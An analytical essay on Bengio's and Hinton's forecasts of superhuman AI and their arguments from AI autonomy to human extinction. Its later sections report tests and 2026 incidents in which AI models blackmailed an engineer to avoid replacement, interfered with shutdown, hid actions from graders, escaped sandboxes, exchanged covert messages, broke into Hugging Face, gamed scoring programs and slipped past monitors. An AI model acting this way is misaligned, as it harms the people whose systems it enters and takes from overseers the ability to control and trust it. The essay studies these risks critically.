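The comparison works best in mathematics, where a proof can show which belief is false. In most other subjects, a model could remove every contradiction and still be wrong. For example, it could keep the belief that all swans are white by classifying Australia's black swans as some other bird.

### From 5% to 95%

Twenty years is the near end of Bengio's old range for human-level AI and the far end of his new one. If each range is a 90% interval with 5% left over on either side, his estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 20 years rose from about 5% to about 95%.

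In terms of odds, the change is:

old odds = 5 / 95 = 1/19

new odds = 95 / 5 = 19

new odds / old odds = 19 × 19 = 361

To justify a move from 5% to 95% under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, what Bengio learned in early 2023 would need to have been 361 times as likely if human-level AI was less than 20 years away as if it was further off. Even a startling chatbot is not such strong evidence, because AI could have mastered fluent language long before the rest of human intelligence. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and general intelligence did not follow. A ratio of 20 would already be strong evidence, and it would have raised Bengio's 5% to about 51%. Hinton gave almost exactly this figure at Oxford in February 2024.

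Bengio's new range is also surprisingly narrow. Its far end is only four times its near end, compared with five times in his old range. Someone who has just been badly wrong about the speed of progress would normally become less sure of dates, so Hinton's refusal to rule out either one year or 100 was a more natural reaction.

The calculation is unfair to Bengio in treating the old 5% as a considered estimate, since he had told Ford that nobody had a clue. His long timeline also rested on the belief that reasoning required new principles, and once that belief proved wrong, he had little reason to stay near 5%. A large revision was justified, but 95% was more than his evidence could support.

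Bengio wrote in the FAQ that people might dispute his range, but he did not see how anyone could reject the possibility that superhuman AI would come soon. His argument does not depend on the exact figure, just as governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will start. He added that society adapts slowly and governments are slow to make policy, so the work had to begin as soon as possible. The European Commission, for example, proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations due to apply later.

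This reply is convincing. If a law takes five years to write and apply, and there is a one in ten chance of superhuman AI within ten years, it makes sense to start now. Bengio needed only a modest probability to make his case to governments, and a lower figure would have been easier to defend.

### Later forecasts

Hinton's forecasts barely moved for the next two years. In his Oxford lecture he gave an even chance within 20 years, which is more cautious than a range of five to 20, although Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* presented it as a further shortening. In April 2025 he told CBS 4 to 19 years, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That was one year less than his 2023 range, although two years had passed. By August he was back to five to 20 in an interview with CNN, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*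 (2025). The far end of his forecast had therefore moved from 2043 to 2045 since 2023.

Late in 2025, Hinton told Senator Bernie Sanders that forecasting AI is like driving in fog, according to Fortune (2025). He thought people could see roughly the next year or two of progress, but nothing a decade ahead. By that account, most of the timeline range he kept repeating was too far ahead to forecast clearly.

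Hinton's tone became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, summarized an October interview in which he judged that governments had perhaps one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing, if models kept improving quickly and began to help develop their successors. He did not say that superintelligence would arrive at the end of that period. In November he spoke in Toronto alongside Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton told the audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

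Christiano went further, and said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful one within six to 12 months. Some newspapers then attributed this forecast to Hinton. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a Danish report, says in its headline that the Nobel laureate warns AI will kill us in three years. But the article quotes Hinton making a much weaker statement, that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than us within 10 years and found it frightening to hear Christiano talk about the next 18 months.

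### METR's measurements

Bengio bases his most recent forecast on the trend in AI models' "time horizons", which are measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

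In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, slides for an October 2025 talk, Bengio (2025) noted that the horizon had doubled every seven months and that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. He concluded that on this curve AI would reach human level within five years. Hinton also used the seven-month figure. In December 2025 he expected AI to be doing month-long software projects within a few years, as Ma (2025) reported for Fortune.

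The best models that autumn had a horizon of roughly two hours. Five years is 60 months, which gives:

doubling every 7 months: about 8.6 doublings, so 2 hours × 380 = 760 hours, or 19 working weeks

doubling every 4 months: 15 doublings, so 2 hours × 32,768 = 65,536 hours, or more than 30 working years

The two results start from the same model but differ by a factor of 86. Bengio could still give a single forecast, because an AI that can be trusted with a 19-week project already does much of what an employer wants from a skilled professional. Hinton's forecast also follows from these numbers. Reaching tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, requires a little over six doublings, which takes less than four years at the slower rate.

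But a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. We can use the curve to predict when a model will finish a long programming project, but it is a much poorer guide to when one will run a school or settle a strike. The curve also doesn't show where human level is, so Bengio had to decide that himself.

Bengio also had to assume that progress would continue at the same rate, but he and Hinton have since given a reason why it might speed up. In September 2026 they joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper on the automation of AI research. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the paper warned this automation could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. Bengio had dismissed this idea in 2016 because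 nobody built AI that way, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

So far the trend has held. In the fourteen months from Bengio's slides to December 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete should have grown from two hours to eight, or one working day, if it doubled every seven months, and to almost three working days if it doubled every four. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the slower rate.

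### The record by December 2026

The five-to-20-year forecasts of 2023 cover the period from 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to call them right or wrong. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, it will come before the range to which Bengio gave 95% confidence, and he will have underestimated the speed of progress twice. Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover makes this a real possibility, because a takeover requires an AI capable of one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected superhuman AI a little later. According to Fortune, he said in late 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot.

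Whether AI has already matched or surpassed humans depends partly on the definition. Bengio's FAQ calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Today's best models arguably meet that standard. But human-level AI usually means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which these models don't yet do. In an example that Huxiu also describes, Hinton discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT. Within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and returned results, which would once have taken about a week. Hinton still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.

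The forecasts that both men abandoned in 2023 are easier to judge. Bengio had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years, and he was wrong by at least a decade. In May 2026 Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within ten years, and that may turn out to be too slow as well. Lichtenberg reports that, that same morning, an AI had proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had tried on it. AI may not yet be better than mathematicians at deciding which problems are worth solving, but if it can already find approaches they missed, it may become better at solving problems in less than ten years.

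Hinton has also made the opposite mistake, predicting in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called this "a bad prediction" and explained that when scans become easier to read, hospitals do more of them. He had forecast what machines would be able to do and assumed that the effect on jobs would follow. His forecasts of superintelligence avoid this mistake as long as they are only about what AI can do, but forecasting extinction also requires predicting what would happen once AI has those abilities.

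## The argument from machine intelligence to human extinction

Bengio had tried to make that further prediction in May 2023, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He set out the core of his argument as two hypotheses, two definitions and three claims:

- Hypothesis 1: brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
- Hypothesis 2: a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass human intelligence, because of the advantages of digital learning.
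- Definition 1: a potentially rogue AI is an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity.
- Definition 2: an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals, perhaps as subgoals of goals that people gave it, and acts to achieve them.
- Claim 1: if both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed.
- Claim 2: such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
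- Claim 3: people could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence.

Claim 1 relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Researchers already used it to train systems that pursue goals, and Bengio saw no obstacle to doing the same with a superintelligent system. Claim 3 is only that people might fail to align the system, which is plausible because alignment has proved difficult over more than two decades of research.

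Claim 2 is true almost by definition, as Bengio acknowledged. A superintelligent AI whose goals don't guarantee people's safety could harm them, and Definition 1 requires only that it could. An AI with slightly wrong goals that lived peacefully alongside people for a thousand years would still count as potentially rogue. The three claims therefore show that a potentially rogue AI is possible, but not whether anyone would build one or whether it would hurt anybody.

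Bengio raised this objection himself. He answered that nobody yet knew how to align an AI well enough, and that a small misalignment does more damage when the system is much more powerful than people. He gave companies as an example. Society wants them to provide useful goods and services without doing harm, but in practice it can only instruct them to make a profit within the law. The more powerful a company is, the better it can exploit the difference. It can lobby for a weaker law, or pollute and pay the fine when the fine is smaller than the profit.

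### Four routes to a rogue AI

Bengio thought the fastest route would be for someone who wants mass death to build a rogue AI. Such people are rare and usually lack the means to kill on that scale. A nuclear weapon takes huge sums of money and expertise to build and destroys one city, whereas many people might be able to follow a published recipe for a rogue AI. Bengio did not expect built-in rules to stop such people, because users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

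This route requires only an AI that is powerful, obedient and easy to get. Bengio also described ways an AI might do something terrible that nobody asked for.

An AI might adopt a harmful subgoal. Bengio imagined a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems. The AI works out that it needs more data and experience to do this, and comes to treat the enemy's population as an obstacle.

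An AI might also take control of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to send a pleasurable current through a wire into its brain. It keeps pressing, stops eating and eventually dies. An AI that could set its own reward might do anything to keep receiving it, disregarding its instructions not to harm people. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

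Competition could make all this more likely. Companies and armies want the most capable AI, and a system that acts on its own may learn faster than one that has to wait for permission. Thousands of engineers make small changes to these systems and people copy the versions that work best, so AI could become steadily more autonomous without anyone planning it. People might therefore keep building the kind of system that can adopt harmful subgoals, though this process would not make an AI hostile.

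### Hinton's subgoals

At the MIT Technology Review conference in May 2023, Hinton said his big worry was that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and noted that some, such as ChatGPT, already had it. Brown reported that he expected such a system to soon realize that more control is "a very good subgoal", since it makes other goals easier to reach. For example, an AI asked to organize a conference would have a reason to take control of the budget, because it could then pay the caterers without waiting for approval.

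The AI wouldn't need a body. Hinton said it could learn to manipulate people by reading every novel ever written and everything Machiavelli wrote, and could then get people to pull levers for it. He pointed out that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, evidently referring to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

Hinton complicated this argument in a September 2026 interview, described in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He imagined an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent AI would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and did not intend for it to kill them.

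This concession weakens one of Bengio's examples. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he imagined an AI that, asked to fix climate change, designs a virus to kill much of the population because its instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. An AI clever enough to design the virus would probably know that nobody wanted it. Both men reply that an AI can know what people want without being motivated to do it. Hinton said of current systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." His argument works if that goal is whatever the words literally require, but if it is what the speaker meant, a more intelligent AI should be safer.

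Another gap in the subgoal argument is that taking control may not be the best way to achieve a particular goal, even if control helps with almost any goal. An AI translating a menu gains nothing from running the electricity grid, and someone would probably switch it off if it tried. Hinton's argument is strong only when the task is hard or open-ended and the AI can expect to succeed in taking control. Superintelligence would make that success more likely, but it would also make many tasks easy enough to do without taking control.

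Bengio gave a more careful version in July 2024. He considered an AI with a main goal and an approximate set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve the goal within any reasonable reading of the rules, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for a reading that lets it succeed, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. On this account, the danger comes from the hardest tasks, and people can test that prediction.

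### LeCun's objection about dominance

LeCun's main objection, which he made in the 2019 debate, is that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. The imaginary sceptic in Bengio's June 2023 FAQ makes much the same point, asking why a machine would have survival and domination instincts when people could simply program it to be a tool.

Bengio agrees with much of this. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct because those without one died out, and he thinks engineers should take care not to give one to AI. But he says someone might do so on purpose, perhaps because they would welcome being ruled by machines. He also says an AI might pursue survival and control as subgoals. Russell had made the same point to LeCun four years earlier, using the example of a coffee-fetching robot that disables the person who might switch it off.

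LeCun is right about instincts, but the argument doesn't depend on AI having them. People have driven more than 900 species to extinction in the last 500 years, according to the FAQ, mostly while trying to achieve something else.

The suggestion that AI should remain a tool is better, and Bengio has built much of his later research on it. But he warned in the FAQ that even a safe tool can easily become part of an agent if someone writes a program that prompts it for ways to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT.

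LeCun had also told Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. The real disagreement is whether engineers can write safeguards that still work when something cleverer than they are is looking for gaps. Bengio pointed out in 2024 that legislators close loopholes only after companies have used them, and that people may not get many chances to do the same with a superintelligence. Engineers also choose how an AI learns rather than writing its behaviour directly, so they have to find out afterwards what it has learned.

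In the FAQ, Bengio told people who would rather rely on the off switch that an AI may gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, that software is easy to copy, and that people who depend on the AI may resist turning it off. The last obstacle can arise even if the AI doesn't resist. A hospital that runs on an AI system can't safely turn it off at short notice, whatever its managers think of the risk.

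### The other AI systems

One objection to Bengio's argument is that it leaves out a step: by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, people should have other AI systems of similar ability to defend them. A reader raised this objection after the Center for AI Safety summarized Bengio's essay in a newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this reader's experience, it was the most common objection from sceptics who accepted that human-level AI was likely.

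Another reader agreed, and noted that a similar argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does include such a step. A third replied that AI might improve too fast for the defenders to be ready, and that the rogue might have an advantage because a defending AI has to be safe as well as powerful.

Bengio gave a similar answer in the FAQ a few weeks later. He agreed that many varied, safe AI systems would help if they were about as intelligent as the rogue AI. But his greatest worry was that someone would find a better algorithm, run it with the huge amounts of data and computing power companies already have, and get an AI far ahead of all the others. The people in charge of it would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and no other AI could stop it if they made a mistake.

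This reply depends on how large the lead would be and how long it would last. A sudden lead could come from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from such research was low with the company's July 2026 models, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This doesn't show that any company has the kind of lead Bengio feared, though it makes the worry less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

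In 2024 Bengio added an argument that doesn't depend on a sudden lead. Good AI systems could lose to a few bad ones, even if they were the majority, if attacking is easier than defending. A rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders would have to find a cure after people had started dying. Human attackers have mostly avoided such weapons because the disease might spread back to them, but an AI can't catch it.

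Killing everyone could still be a bad plan for an AI that wanted to survive, because it would need somebody to run the power stations, as Hinton said in 2023, and to repair the computers. Bengio noted that robotics lagged well behind other abilities, but argued that a self-preserving AI with robots to do its physical work would have a clear incentive to remove the only beings who could turn it off. Loss of control could therefore come years before extinction, or never lead to it. An AI following a murderer's instructions might not wait for the robots, because it might not care about its own survival.

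### The formula in the FAQ

Bengio did add the missing step to his argument in June 2023. The FAQ begins with a poll that asks experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments make no relevant change to regulation:

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the probability, if A happens, that someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
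- PC is the probability, if A happens, that someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- PD is the probability, if A happens and then B or C does, that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The formula is:

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It multiplies the chance that B doesn't happen by the chance that C doesn't, which gives the chance of neither, and then subtracts this from 1. With every probability at 0.5:

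risk = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.1875, or about 19%

The 19% is an illustration, not Bengio's own estimate. It also covers more than extinction, because he counted severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic. The next table shows how the risk changes when one probability varies and the other three stay at 0.5.

| Probability that changes | Risk if it is 0.1 | Risk if it is 0.9 |
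|---|---|---|
| PA (people can build it) | 3.8% | 33.8% |
| PB (someone wants a catastrophe) | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| PC (someone makes it misaligned) | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| PD (defences work) | 33.8% | 3.8% |

The risk is much more sensitive to PA and PD than to PB or PC, because B and C are alternative causes of the same disaster. Even if nobody gave an AI a murderous goal, which would make PB zero, the risk would fall only from about 19% to 12.5%. This is a good reason not to treat AI safety purely as a matter of keeping the technology away from bad people.

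The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably are not. If many people have a superhuman AI, both deliberate and accidental disasters become more likely. If B and C always happen together, the chance of at least one is 0.5 and the risk is 12.5%. If they never happen together, one of them is certain and the risk is 25%. The assumption therefore changes the result by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with how much experts disagree about the four probabilities.

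Because of that disagreement, the order of averaging matters. Suppose a pessimist gives 0.9 for A, B and C and 0.1 for D, while an optimist gives 0.1 for A, B and C and 0.9 for D. Their average answer to every question is 0.5, and putting these averages into the formula gives a risk of 19%. But the pessimist's answers give a risk of 80% and the optimist's give 0.2%, so the average of their risks is 40%. Bengio told readers to average the results of the formula, which is the correct method and here gives the higher number.

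The weakest part of the formula is D, which refers to "existing" defences. If that means the defences of 2023, D leaves out the AI defenders the forum reader had in mind. The formula also uses the same value of PD for any number of rogue systems, although one should be easier to stop than a hundred.

### A thousandfold cut in access

Bengio remarked in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". We can check this with a simple model. Suppose N people have access to a superhuman AI, and each independently has a small chance p of doing something catastrophic with it. The expected number of dangerous users is N × p, and the chance that there is at least one is approximately:

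1 − e^(−N × p)

Cutting access a thousandfold divides N by 1,000. The effect depends on how many dangerous users there were to begin with:

| Expected dangerous users before the cut | Chance of at least one before | Chance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% | 995-fold |
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% | 632-fold |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6-fold |
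| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | none |

Bengio's remark is right if the expected number of dangerous users is well below one, and is still roughly right at one. It fails when the number is high, because removing 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous users doesn't help much if several remain.

A large number of dangerous users is quite possible. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's first 100 million users would do something catastrophic with a superhuman AI, there would be 1,000 dangerous users, and cutting the number of people with access a thousandfold would still leave a 63% chance that at least one of them had it. Somebody had already, as a joke, used a program called Chaos-GPT to tell an AI to destroy humanity. But if only a few thousand midsize companies could run a superhuman AI, the expected number of dangerous users might be close to one.

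The model also assumes that people lose access at random. Bengio wanted to choose who kept it, and to give important decisions to a committee of people with high ethical standards and rigorous training. This would lower p as well as N, so his plan could work better than the table suggests. It would do less to prevent accidents among the people who kept access, and the most serious incidents of 2026 began inside AI companies.

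### Tests of self-preservation and deception

In 2023 the argument that an AI would resist being switched off was almost entirely theoretical. Ma reports that Hinton has since cited cases in which an AI tried to blackmail someone who threatened its task. The best-known case comes from a test Anthropic described in 2025. Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs it threatened to reveal the affair. The same year, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had OpenAI's o3 model work through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

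These results show that models can act to preserve themselves without anyone telling them to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen outside a test. Anthropic had deliberately left Claude few other ways to avoid being replaced, and the human writing used to train models includes many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. An AI that blackmails someone in imitation of a story is still dangerous, but its behavior doesn't confirm that it worked out survival as a subgoal.

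The evidence on deception is similarly mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to its task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the program grading it, and left this out of its written notes. Nearly all the severe cases involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved, though not completely free of such behaviour.

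Anthropic said in the same report that the model's skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. This supports Bengio's claim that power amplifies misalignment, since a model that breaks rules less often than its predecessor can still do more harm if it is much better at breaking them.

### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence, because the models entered real systems and nobody had designed the situation to make them misbehave. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent, meaning a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to have no access to the internet or to the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round both restrictions, swapped messages through a shared internal system, and in July broke into Hugging Face,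 a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

The attack fits Bengio's prediction that the hardest tasks would cause the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many of them were impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

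The incident is also the clearest example so far of what Hinton meant by control as a subgoal. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the whole group. Nobody had given them this goal. But they sought control over computer systems for a test, and the incident doesn't show that they would have gone on to seek control over people.

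The attack on Hugging Face supports part of Bengio's argument about an AI that seizes its own reward. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got the answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it or tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Bengio had also predicted that the AI would then defend its reward against anyone who might take it away, but the investigators didn't find that.

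The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. This counts against the idea that any capable agent will try to preserve itself, but not against the view that survival is worth pursuing only when it helps with a goal. The simple subgoal argument doesn't explain why agents helped the group when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorized communication came from training that taught models to work in teams.

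There was even less evidence for Hinton's claim that AI would manipulate people into acting for it. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small, obvious tests of a trick they meant to use on the scorer. When one agent suggested emailing an outsider to ask for access to some data, another refused to allow it. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and would not take part.

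Anthropic described four smaller incidents in an assessment published in September. In each, a single copy of Claude entered real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it some. One model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get an email account, found that it needed a phone number, and looked for money to pay for the number. The account, the number and the money were all subgoals of an exercise that had nothing to do with money.

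Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model halted its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the case. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased, but found no goals beyond the exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. These cases therefore support Bengio's view that an AI can do harm while pursuing a goal people gave it, but not the picture of an AI with secret long-term plans.

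Such behaviour also occurred outside these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. By then METR had documented dozens of cases in which agents at the major AI companies acted against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported further cases at OpenAI. Ten days later, Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again, after the company had strengthened its security. These incidents make LeCun's confidence that engineers will build in adequate safeguards look harder to defend, at least for the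 kind of AI companies build now.

The evidence about defences is more encouraging. OpenAI calculated that its existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running on those tests. Models were also over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Ordinary precautions might therefore have prevented the attack. But in late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the systems as simulated.

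Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought agents could probably run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. They could then recruit later models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of how it developed new AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems, which would let the agents seize real power.

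Cotra's 50% is an impression of how far the behaviour has come, not a probability. Her scenario shows how a takeover might begin without a superintelligence, and why the best-placed defenders might fail if the rogue agents help to build them. But it requires the agents to stay hidden for a long time from people who are looking for them, and the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. One reader of her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. The agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and found that communicating and hiding information helped. That explanation would hardly reassure Hinton and Bengio, who expect the danger to arise in this way.

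## Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning, and Hinton's different account

Bengio had known the main argument for loss of control since 2019, when he read Russell's book in draft, but he continued the same research for more than three years. He has explained the delay several times, and has blamed himself more over time. Hinton also put off worrying until 2023, but he attributes this mostly to a mistake about computers and brains.

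### From "natural defenses" to "motivated reasoning"

In the months after the pause letter, David Remnick asked Bengio on The New Yorker Radio Hour why people had not foreseen the danger earlier. Bengio answered that a marginal group had, and that most researchers had expected AI to take much longer to get this good. He added that researchers find it more comfortable to think their work is good for humanity than that it could be very destructive, and said "we have these natural defenses". He was describing people in general and didn't say that this had happened to him.

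In August Bengio applied the idea to himself. He wrote that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally", and that he had kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". At the time, he had believed that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them, that society would benefit greatly from AI long before it faced any danger, and that human-level AI was so far off that it would probably work quite differently, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance. He wrote that people tend to brush aside the thought that their work may be destructive, or to take comfort in reassuring arguments, but he did not say outright that this was why he had held these beliefs.

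Bengio emphasized his family more in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI. He said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about the future of his children and his grandchild. Later he mentioned "motivated cognition", but only to explain why an AI that learns to imitate people may not give honest answers.

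Bengio gave his harshest account of his own reasoning in October 2026, in an open letter to researchers at AI companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", meaning that he had judged the evidence so as to reach the conclusion he wanted. He had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would be sure to deal with it in time. When ChatGPT came out, he wrote, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

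This is a much stronger claim than the one he made in 2023, because motivated reasoning means letting his wishes decide the answer, while looking the other way means only neglecting the question. The letter contains no new evidence about what he was thinking before 2023. He also writes in the letter that he felt he had no choice as soon as ChatGPT came out, but in the essay he describes spending the first weeks looking for its failures and growing worried over several months. The essay is probably more reliable on the order of events, because he wrote it less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

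Bengio also wanted the letter's readers to consider leaving their jobs. By admitting that he had once fooled himself about his work, he could tactfully suggest that they might be doing the same. He may understand himself better now than he did in 2023, but he also had a reason to describe his self-deception in strong terms.

### What ChatGPT changed and what his grandson changed

Bengio says that in 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 made him think the danger was closer, but that love for his family made him act.

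People can agree about a probability and still disagree about what to do. Bengio gives the example of the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Before 2023, Bengio treated extinction from AI much as Fermi treated the chain reaction. He could have moved to Szilard's position without changing his forecast.

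Bengio's forecast did change, and his grandson's age helps show how much this mattered. The boy was 20 months old in August 2023, so he was born around December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Bengio had a grandson to worry about throughout 2022, so the boy's birth can't explain why Bengio changed his mind the following winter, but his new forecast can. He used to think human-level AI was about 50 years away, which meant the boy would be middle-aged when it arrived. Under his new forecast of 5 to 20 years, the boy would be between 6 and 21.

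But the old forecast also put human-level AI within the boy's expected lifetime. Bengio could have found that alarming too, but apparently he didn't. So he is probably right that the evidence was not enough by itself, and that he had to imagine particular people suffering the consequences before he would change his work. He said in the FAR.AI talk that the emotion that made him go against his previous beliefs was "love, not fear".

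### Hinton's regret

Hinton's account contains much less psychology. He had believed that artificial networks would improve by becoming more like brains. When he stopped believing this, he also stopped thinking that superintelligence was far away. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm during Nobel week in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that "we could worry about it later", and he wished he had thought about the problem sooner. Alan Turing had implied in about one sentence in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would be the end of us, but Hinton said most people don't think about such a problem until it gets close.

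Hinton thought superintelligence was far off because of his mistaken belief about brains. That belief doesn't explain why he thought a distant danger could wait, a mistake Bengio also made. Hinton describes this mistake as a failure to think ahead and does not suggest that he was protecting himself from an unpleasant conclusion.

News reports have disagreed about whether Hinton regrets his work. When he left Google, Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work, but its source, the New York Times, had written only that a part of him did. Six months later, The New Yorker stated that he didn't. He had recently answered a journalist with the words "a song for you" and a link to Édith Piaf singing "Non, je ne regrette rien".

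According to TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, Hinton distinguishes ordinary regret from "guilty regret", which he defines as regret for something you knew was wrong when you did it. He says he feels no guilty regret. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as saying that in the same circumstances he "would do the same again".

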